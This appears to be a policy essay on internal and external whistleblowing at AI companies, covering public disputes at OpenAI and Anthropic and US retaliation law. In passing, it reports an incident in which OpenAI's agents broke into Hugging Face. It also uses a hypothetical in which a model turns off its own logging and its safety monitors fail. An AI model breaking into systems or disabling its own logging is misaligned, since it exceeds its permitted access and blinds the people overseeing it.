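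Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report safety concerns confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so reports go to an agency that neither employs the people reporting nor enforces the rules. NASA removes names before it shares the information. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

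A large number of reports to such a system would show that people trust it enough to use it, but not that anyone fixed the faults. To learn whether formal dissent harms careers, a researcher would have to compare the later promotions, appraisals and departures of people who filed objections with those of similar colleagues who didn't. In AI, the aviation approach suits a near miss that many developers could learn from better than a fault in one unreleased model, because nobody could use a report to stop the launch if the company's name had been removed.

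### The figures AI companies would have to publish

AIWI wants AI companies to track the number of internal reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI found no performance indicators or commitment to regular reporting in OpenAI's 2026 policy. SB 53 already requires large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries, so they should have some of this data.

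To show whether a channel fixes faults, a company would have to break down its totals of reports, handling times and changes by route, and say how many concerns it confirmed and how often it decided before the launch. An average handling time of 20 days might look respectable in an annual report, but a 20-day wait would have been useless to the evaluator.

Retaliation is harder to measure. Under its policy, OpenAI checks for it 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. But a manager can wait until the next bonus round to punish someone, so a company should follow people who raised safety concerns for at least a year or two. It should publish their rates of dismissal, resignation and promotion beside those of colleagues in similar jobs. It could also use an anonymous line with two-way messages to ask people who reported that way about the same outcomes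 without learning who they are.

One company would rarely have enough cases to compare retaliation rates between two reporting channels. To reliably detect a difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent, a researcher needs about 200 people in each group, and a single developer might have three employees who went to a regulator. Publishing figures on so few people could also reveal who they are. Companies would have to pool their figures over several years through an independent body.

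Even then, they could supply only half the comparison, because a company shouldn't know which of its staff have reported confidentially to the state. The independent body would need to survey current and former staff at every large developer and ask whether they had noticed a safety problem, whom they told first, whether anyone fixed it before release, and what happened to them afterwards. Only that survey could count the people who noticed a problem and told nobody.

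## How internal reporting has gone at AI companies

Until someone runs such a survey, most of the evidence about internal reporting at AI companies comes from a few public disputes, most of them at OpenAI. These disputes became public because an employee was fired or resigned. In the firings, the company holds nearly all the documents that could show which side is right.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the board memo

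Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, human resources then told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

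OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also says the company questioned him at length before the dismissal about his views on security and his team's loyalty. An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

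If his account is right, his memo reached the board, the highest internal channel, and the company punished him for sending it. An internal-first rule would not have helped him, because he had already done what such a rule requires. Nor would it have protected the document he sent to three outside researchers, because they are not a public authority. A strict version that required staff to go through their managers before approaching the board could have counted against him.

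The memo's role in the dismissal is still disputed. To judge it, an outsider would need to read the document he shared and learn whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for sending drafts to researchers.

### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements, which made departing staff promise never to criticise the company, became public in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause threatening to do so should not have been in its documents. The company then began releasing former staff from the promise. By the time of the Right to Warn letter in June, OpenAI had faced "a string of recent controversies" over such agreements, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

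Whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI used illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements, according to a letter Senator Grassley (2024) sent to Altman on August 1. Grassley worried that the agreements were stopping staff from making protected disclosures to regulators. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed each time.

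If staff really needed the company's permission to contact a regulator, they faced a harsher restriction than an internal-first rule. An internal-first rule would let them contact the regulator after notifying the company, but the company might never give permission.

Grassley also cited Washington Post reports that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date the company had set for itself, and that this led several current and former employees to speak out. They had roughly the evaluator's problem, a fixed launch date and too little time to test.

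The exit agreements obstructed external reporting but left internal reporting open. The habeas interference exception would help little here, because it excuses people who could not use the first remedy, which in this case is internal reporting. A former employee who believes she can't speak to a regulator can tell only the company, and an internal-first rule would send her there anyway. The SEC complaint is an allegation, though, and Grassley's letter does not establish that the agreements broke the law.

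### An executive's dismissal and a public resignation

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company says the dismissal was for other conduct. Arguing against a launch is an internal report in the ordinary sense, but it may not count as one legally, because someone who criticises a product in a planning meeting may never have said that it was illegal or dangerous to the public. If the objection did count, the executive had already met the requirement to report internally, and the remaining dispute is about why the company dismissed them.

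Several other well-known people left AI companies that winter. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that so many exits in a short time pointed to an ethical problem, but acknowledged that turnover is normal at big technology firms. Departures alone are weak evidence about reporting channels, since people also leave for better jobs.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a series of social media posts that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His posts reached an audience of 100 million within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave. He told her that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

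Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

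It isn't clear whether Coxon raised his worries inside Anthropic before he left, but an internal-first rule would probably have achieved little. He objected to a strategy the executives had chosen, so a report would have told them nothing new. The judges in *Halet* gave the same reason for not sending an employee back to his superiors. Anthropic's reporting policy covers breaches of its scaling policy, and may not have covered his complaint. Protection from retaliation would not have helped much either, because he chose to resign and give up the equity.

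Coxon went to the public first and to a public authority nearly four weeks later, the reverse of the order European law prefers. On October 5 he told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified and stressed their focus on safety. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon would probably have received nothing under it, since a reckless strategy isn't necessarily a finable violation.

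### The October 2026 dismissals

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

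Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told her magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. On October 9 it added that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the decisions were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

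The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but wrote that nobody had raised this with them, so they had had no chance to answer it.

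They give different reasons for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He responds that "talking to METR was my job". According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, the company was still developing its policies while he worked on it, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

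Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By his account, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

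Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, which involves no outsiders, she had the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

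If that account is complete, Wang promptly used an internal channel to report her own mistake, and colleagues will learn from her dismissal to keep quiet about theirs. But OpenAI has not confirmed that reason or those that Korbak and Balesni describe, and its reference to a breach beyond what they disclosed suggests it would dispute them. It has praised the three for being willing to "speak up and challenge ideas", which is consistent with its denial but doesn't prove it.

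Both accounts could be partly true. A company may find a real breach of its information rules and also be quicker to dismiss people whose views have become inconvenient. An investigator would want the written policies in force in September, the messages the three sent, and the records of how OpenAI treated other staff who had shared similar material. OpenAI has published none of these, and the former employees probably can't publish company documents without violating its information rules, which they deny having done before.

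Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. By early December, no lawsuit by the three researchers or change to OpenAI's reporting policy appeared to have become public.

### When the company invites evaluators in

OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorised disclosure to third parties, so the dispute over Korbak and Balesni depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Suppose the evaluator's company hires a laboratory to check its monitors, makes her the laboratory's contact, and agrees to share logs from the model already on sale. On a call, someone from the laboratory asks whether the next model has the same weakness, and she says that the next model turns off its own logging. She has honestly answered a sensible question from an invited expert, but she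 may also have revealed a fault in an unreleased product without permission.

If a company defined an outsider as anyone who isn't on its payroll, every message to the laboratory would be an external disclosure, and she could not do her job without breaking the rule. It could instead define an outsider as anyone it hasn't authorised to receive the information. That is more workable, but whether a disclosure breaks the rule then depends on how clearly the company has written the authorisation and on whether a manager's spoken approval counts. Korbak and Balesni both say they stayed within what their seniors had accepted, while OpenAI says its policies were clear.

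An internal-first rule for reports of wrongdoing would not have settled this, because neither side describes Korbak's messages to METR as such reports. Balesni had already discussed his work with the board and executives. If a company extended the rule to messages to evaluators, a contact who sends METR twenty messages a day would have to clear each one with a manager, and the evaluators would learn only what managers wanted them to know.

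*Ross v. Blake*, the case on prison grievances, excuses prisoners from following grievance rules that no ordinary prisoner could work out. That exception might also fit an employee whose company was still writing its rules when she had to act. It would be hard to use if OpenAI has a clear written policy that covers the messages. The unpublished documents matter because they could show whether it does.

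One practical answer comes from British law, which lets an employer's own procedure name outsiders who may receive reports. An AI company could list the people at the laboratory who may receive information, the models and documents they may see, and the manager who decides doubtful cases within a day. If the company then dismissed a contact, it would have to identify which item on the list she had ignored. The three researchers asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations.

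The dismissals have also become an argument for regulation. In an opinion article, the advocates Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch attacked OpenAI for promising openness to evaluators and then dismissing people who had talked to them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes Altman's September 12 remark that "employee-like access" for evaluators was a great idea. The contrast looks bad for OpenAI, but Altman's remark did not authorise any particular disclosure, and a company can welcome evaluators while deciding what each employee may send them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, criticises AI companies more broadly because they alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and this criticism is harder to answer.

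More employees will probably face this problem soon, because outside assessors will each need someone inside the company to talk to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president signed in late September, commits companies to working with an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI also said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### What staff know about their channels

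The researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they are not neutral witnesses, and they had left the company. Evidence from current staff is thin. AIWI reports in *AI Companies* that a large share of the current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies it interviewed did not know or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap and using it would make their working lives harder.

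One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences, though not dismissal, for using an official channel. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal reporting. If that is accurate, an employee could reveal that she had a concern just by trying to find out how to raise it.

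AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who already distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a group that helps whistleblowers. The page is undated, but its table shows OpenAI as the only company with a public policy, so the interviews may predate December 2025, when Anthropic published its own. The interviews can show that some staff don't understand or trust the channels, but not how common this is now.

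Even so, employees' ignorance of the channels is a serious problem for an internal-first rule. An employee who has never heard of the anonymous line can't be expected to use it before calling a regulator, and under a rule like New York's she might learn of the requirement only after losing her protection. The yearly notice that SB 53 requires should help covered employees in California if they read it.

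### Why successful reports stay out of sight

Some of the better evidence that internal discussion has worked at OpenAI comes from people it dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that until October they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. They may have described this culture generously because they wanted to preserve it, but they had little reason to flatter the company. They gave no example of a report leading the company to fix a fault or delay a launch.

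Examples of internal reports that led to a fix are hard to find. An engineer who points out a broken monitor in a meeting is doing her job, and nobody records it as a report. If the company fixes the monitor, she has no grievance to take to a journalist, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to describe the fault. The company could disclose the episode itself, but it would have to admit that it nearly released an unsafe model. Most of its lawyers would advise against that, especially during other lawsuits.

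When a case settles, outsiders also don't learn how a court would have ruled. AIWI mentions that Google tried to have a court throw out a claim that it had wrongfully dismissed someone over a complaint about research misconduct, and later settled. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or only because it wants to avoid the cost of a trial.

AIWI found that none of the major AI companies publishes figures on how well its reporting system works. By contrast, 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Without such figures, outsiders would not know if the evaluator's report succeeded. If her manager had the logging repaired on day five and the company launched on day 14, the launch would look the same to them as if she had never found the fault.

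## Where protection from retaliation must replace the interference exception

If the company fires the evaluator for emailing her manager about the logging, an interference exception would let her call the attorney general without finishing the internal procedure. But she would have no salary, no access to the test logs and perhaps no right to stay in the country. The exception deals only with the procedure, not with these more serious losses.

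The interference exception suits a prisoner better than an AI evaluator because it gives back what officials took from him. When Indiana prison officials kept a man from sending his appeal papers, he lost a hearing, but a court could still give him one. The evaluator loses her pay, her unvested shares and possibly her visa, and a regulator can't return any of these by agreeing to read her report.

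The exception also comes too late to influence her first decision. Suppose she has $1.2 million in unvested shares and thinks that reporting carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, so her expected loss is $240,000. Letting her report outside the company after a dismissal doesn't change that figure, but a law that gave her an even chance of recovering the shares would halve it. If the expected loss keeps her from reporting at all, the exception never applies.

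### When an excuse is enough

Prisoners face reprisals too, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Under *Ross v. Blake*, a guard's threats can make a grievance procedure unavailable, and the prisoner may then go straight to court. But he still lives among the same guards. Kyle Richards, for example, sued over both the alleged threats and the alleged abuse. Prisoners therefore need protection from retaliation as well as an excuse from the grievance procedure. Protection matters more for the evaluator, because she can avoid the risk of retaliation entirely by saying nothing.

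An outside report can cure the harm done by some kinds of interference with AI staff. If a manager buries an evaluator's email or the board committee refuses to see her, she loses time but keeps her job. Once she may go to an authority, she is roughly where she would have been without the internal step. The interference exception works well in these cases, and a legislature would gain little by making her sue.

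| What the company does | What permission to report outside achieves | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loses or ignores the report | Cures most of the harm | A dated receipt, a copy to the board and an automatic end to the wait |
| Threatens or dismisses her | Lets her report, but restores nothing | Protection that a court can enforce quickly |
| Makes her sign a contract that forbids outside reports | Little, if she believes the contract | A ban on such clauses, with penalties for using them |
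| Accuses her of mishandling information | Little, because the report may become the alleged misconduct | A safe harbour for documents given to an authority |

### Matching the remedy to the interference

Ignored reports require the least legal intervention. The company's system could send the evaluator a receipt as soon as she files, and she could keep it outside the company's computers. A director could receive a copy of the report the same day, rather than in the quarterly summary that SB 53 requires. If the company had not answered by day five, the wait would end automatically. She would not have to prove that anyone deliberately ignored the report, which is usually the hardest part of claiming an interference exception.

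Stopping threats and dismissal requires a law that forbids them and a court that can enforce it. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would stop employers from discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing people who make protected reports. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't explicitly protect a person who helps a colleague make a disclosure or refuses an unlawful order. If an engineer refused a manager's order to delete an evaluator's logs, the bill might not cover him.

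Declaring a contract that silences staff void helps only the employees who know it is void, because the others still believe they must keep quiet. SB 53 already bans such contracts. Under the federal bill, no contract could waive an employee's rights, and an agreement to arbitrate first would not keep her out of court. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to go further and copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC. Under that rule, the SEC can punish a company for the clause itself, without proof that it stopped a particular employee.

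That depends on someone enforcing the rule. In March 2026, the law firm Debevoise told companies in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* that the SEC had made such cases a lower priority. An AI law could reduce this problem by also letting state attorneys general and employees enforce the ban.

Accusations about information are the hardest to deal with, because the evaluator can hardly prove the fault without test logs. SB 53 protects her for "disclosing information" to an authority, but its whistleblower section doesn't mention copying or keeping documents. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that copying confidential files broke trade secret law and isn't protected. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not help her if the danger she reported wasn't illegal.

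A legislature could write a fairly narrow safe harbour. It might protect an employee who gives an authority documents that she obtained through her ordinary work and that bear on her report, if she sends them securely and takes no more than the authority reasonably needs. It would not cover taking model weights or working exploits unless the authority asked for them. Such a rule would not have settled the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, which is partly about communication with outside safety organisations rather than public authorities.

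### People who cannot safely use the channel

An incapacity exception has the same problem. It helps an employee who is in hospital when the internal deadline passes, because she needs only more time or permission to skip the internal report. It does much less for people who are able to report but would face retaliation if they did.

Contractors are one such group. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) may have no login for the company's reporting line. An exception could excuse him from using it, but SB 53 would still not protect him from losing the contract. LawAI suggests that a long-term, full-time contractor for one company might persuade a court that he is really an employee, but he couldn't be sure of that before reporting. The federal bill would cover the red-teamer.

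Congress has had to close this kind of gap before. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later extended the Act to subsidiaries. An AI law that covers only a developer's own staff could lead to the same disputes over whether outside evaluators are protected.

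Visa holders need to be able to stay and work while their case is decided, which neither being excused from reporting internally nor back pay provides. Under a federal rule dating from 2017, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, but a court may take years to decide whether the dismissal was lawful. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation if the employer does it because of a protected report. If the worker made a credible showing, the Department of Homeland Security would give her permission to work and suspend removal for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. It makes sense to provide this help before she wins the case, because a judgment in her favour is worth much less if she has already had to move her family abroad.

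Other employees don't know the law. The evaluator might not know whether her finding is a "catastrophic risk", and she has two weeks to find a lawyer who does. A rule that forgives honest mistakes about whom to report to would help her, as would free independent advice. AIWI connects staff with lawyers and runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. But AIWI is a small charity and can't do this for a whole industry, so a legislature that makes staff use a complicated procedure should probably pay for the advice.

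Many employees also see only part of the evidence. An engineer may know that the logging fails but have no access to the second monitor that might catch the failure. Excusing him from reporting internally first wouldn't give him that information, and neither would a lawyer. The rule already in SB 53 and the federal bill is useful here because it protects an employee who reasonably believes his report, even if he turns out to be wrong. The authority can then ask the company for the rest of the evidence.

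### What each side has to prove

A company that dismisses someone for reporting a fault usually gives another reason, such as missed deadlines or a breach of the information policy, and that reason may be partly true. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

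Modern whistleblower laws deal with this by splitting the burden of proof. Under SB 53, as FindLaw reproduces it, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The report need not be the only reason or the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had reported nothing. The heavier burden therefore falls on the company, which holds most of the records.

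The federal bill borrows the same two steps from an aviation whistleblower law. California's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that they also apply under the state's general whistleblower law, so the billing engineer in San Francisco would have them too if he reported a violation under that law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, says the ruling makes such claims harder to defend against.

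The main recent case on this test is *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS who had to certify that his reports to customers were independent. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of a trading desk pressed him to make the reports more favourable to their business. He told his supervisor, who warned him not to alienate the desk. The supervisor later recommended removing Murray, despite having recently given him a strong review, and UBS dismissed him. Murray had reported the pressure only internally, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports.

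A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that if an employer treats an employee worse because of his report, he need not also show that it bore him ill will. The evaluator could therefore win even if her manager liked her and thought dismissing her was best for the launch.

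Murray still hasn't been paid. In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out his verdict again, this time over the meaning of "contributing factor". The trial judge had told jurors that it covered anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court objected that this let them ask whether whistleblowing tends to lead to dismissal in general, rather than whether it affected Murray's (*Murray v. UBS Securities Appendix*, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a factor must "actually cause or help cause" the decision, not merely influence it. Murray lost an award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for legal bills.

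He told the Supreme Court in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. The justices declined to hear the case that November, eight years after the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). If Congress passes the AI bill with the borrowed test, an evaluator in Manhattan could face a stricter standard than colleagues in much of the country. Congress could prevent this by defining the term.

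To make the first step easier, Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. They took the idea from California's SB 497, a 2023 act that changed the state's general employment laws (LegiScan, *CA SB497*, 2023). SB 53's own section has no such presumption, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be able to rely on one.

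### Keeping the job while the case continues

Winning after eleven years is of little use to someone whose shares lapse in three months. The more valuable protection is an early order that keeps the employee in her job, or at least on the payroll, until a court decides.

SB 53 is strong on this. The evaluator can ask a superior court for a temporary order, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it doesn't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

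The federal bill is similar on paper, but employers can ignore the reinstatement orders it provides for. It adopts the aviation law's procedure, under which the Labor Department must order preliminary reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause. An employer's objection doesn't suspend the order, according to the statutory text in Jones Day's *Immediate Reinstatement of Terminated Employees Under the Federal Whistleblower Statutes* (2010).

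In October 2022 the Labor Department ordered ExxonMobil to rehire two computational scientists who said the company had dismissed them for leaking to the media their concerns about improper conduct. ExxonMobil refused, and the scientists asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order. The judge held that he had no power to enforce a preliminary order. Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a "growing chorus" of district courts that have ruled the same way.

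Meanwhile, the case at the department had been running for more than 1,150 days. The scientists used their right to take a slow case to court, which ended the department's proceeding. A federal appeals court then held that this had also ended the reinstatement order, as Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA* recounts. If the scientists had stayed at the department, they would have kept the order but couldn't have enforced it.

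The AI bill would probably create the same choice, since it lets a person go to court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. Whistleblower Network News' *Close Loopholes Airline Safety Whistleblower Law* calls the lack of enforcement a drafting oversight and urges Congress to correct it. Gitau and colleagues ask for court orders like California's. This may be the most useful change to the bill for AI staff, because so much of their pay depends on still being employed on a particular date.

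### Remedies and deadlines

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Covered employees | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Where a claim starts | State court | Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days |
| Early relief | Court order on reasonable cause, which stays in force during an appeal | Preliminary reinstatement, which courts have declined to enforce |
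| Final relief | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs |
| Deadline | None in the section, so general Californian limits apply | Probably 90 days to complain to the department, with longer limits for going to court |

Employees could miss the deadline for the federal complaint because the bill allows much longer to sue. A person has six years from the retaliation, or three years from learning the material facts, with a final limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing whichever of the first two periods ends later. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the procedure the bill borrows allowed 90 days to do so in the U.S. Code (2001). If the company dismissed the evaluator on March 1, she would have until May 30. If she spent that time on an internal appeal, she could lose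 the federal claim with nearly six years apparently left to sue, much as a prisoner loses a claim through procedural default. The borrowed procedure does allow another person to file for her, which would help if she were ill.

Lost equity is another gap. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half is cash, doubling a year's back pay on the cash alone gives $557,000. That covers a year of ordinary vesting, but not several years of forfeited grants or shares that have since tripled in value. Courts might also count unvested equity, but the law is unsettled, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. Naming equity in the bill would remove the doubt.

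Penalties paid to the government are too small to deter a large developer. LawAI explains that the penalty for retaliation under SB 53 is at most $10,000, and that the $1 million limit mentioned in Greenberg Traurig's summary of the law, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), applies to other breaches. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or $5 million for the same company. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the individuals who authorise it.

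A federal law that covers more workers might still leave the evaluator with less protection than she has now. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect employees and contractors at any employer, but only when they report violations of federal law. If the act also displaced SB 53's whistleblower chapter, she would lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that involved no such violation.

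### Why a company's promise may not be enough

OpenAI's promise not to retaliate covers far more reports than SB 53 does, but an employee probably couldn't enforce it. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the policy clearly says it does and the employment contract doesn't take that right away. Courts in some states have treated a staff handbook as part of the contract, but a signed at-will clause makes that much harder to argue.

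AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The improvements did not include binding language on retaliation. This omission matters most for reports that no statute covers, because the company's promise may then be the employee's only protection. An example is a warning in California about a lawful danger that might kill 20 people.

She might also be unable to see how the company handled her report. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't rule out withholding discussions of reports and investigations under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court. Debevoise advises companies that bringing in outside lawyers may strengthen a claim of privilege. A company may have good reasons to keep legal advice private, but privilege could also hide the message that shows why it dismissed her.

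A company that wants staff to rely on its promise not to retaliate can put it in their contracts. The clause could bar the company from dismissing anyone for a good-faith safety report, have a neutral arbitrator or court decide disputes, and keep shares vesting until a dispute is decided. If executives refused to sign such a clause, that would suggest they have been advised that the current wording doesn't bind them.

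### One dismissal under two rules

Suppose the evaluator works in San Francisco on an H-1B visa. On day 0 she emails her manager the logs and quotes the passage in the company's published framework that promises working monitors. On day 10 the company fires her for copying test logs to a personal drive. The launch is still scheduled for day 14.

Under an internal-first rule with only an interference exception, she can call the attorney general on day 10, even though the internal review has five weeks left. The attorney general's staff ask for the logs, but she has had to hand back her copy. The company tells them that a second monitor catches the problem, and launches on time. Her unvested shares lapse. By about day 70 she has to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Four months later the state establishes that the framework was misleading and fines the company, but this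 leaves her no better off.

With full protection, she sends the authority a sealed copy of the logs on day 0, and a safe harbour covers the disclosure. On day 12 she asks a court for a temporary order. She shows the judge her email, the ten-day gap and a strong performance review from the previous month. The judge finds reasonable cause and orders the company to keep her on paid leave, let her shares continue to vest and maintain her visa sponsorship.

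At trial she produces a message in which her manager complained about "this logging business two weeks out", which is good evidence that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed an evaluator who copied the same logs but reported nothing. But its records show that four colleagues who had copied logs to personal drives received only a warning, so she wins. If the company had dismissed all four, it would probably win, and it should.

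California already provides the split burden of proof and the temporary order. The safe harbour, the sealed copy and the visa protection are only proposals. Even together, these measures wouldn't delay the launch, because the employee's lawsuit is about her job. Only managers or an authority can stop the launch, so she still needs permission to report outside the company immediately. Protection from retaliation must replace the exception in making it safe to speak, but it can't get the warning to someone who can act.

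### Employers' objections

Managers worry that a weak employee will report a minor fault just before a bad review and become impossible to dismiss. UBS made a version of this argument to the Supreme Court, saying innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The justices answered that the second step already protects such employers, because a company wins if it would have taken the same action against an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing.

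That answer is right in principle, but "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard, and a company with poor records will sometimes lose a case it deserved to win. A 90-day presumption would make such losses more common. Companies can reduce this risk by recording performance problems when they arise, before anyone reports a concern. If a manager starts a file on the evaluator the day after her email, the file will mostly be evidence for the evaluator's side.

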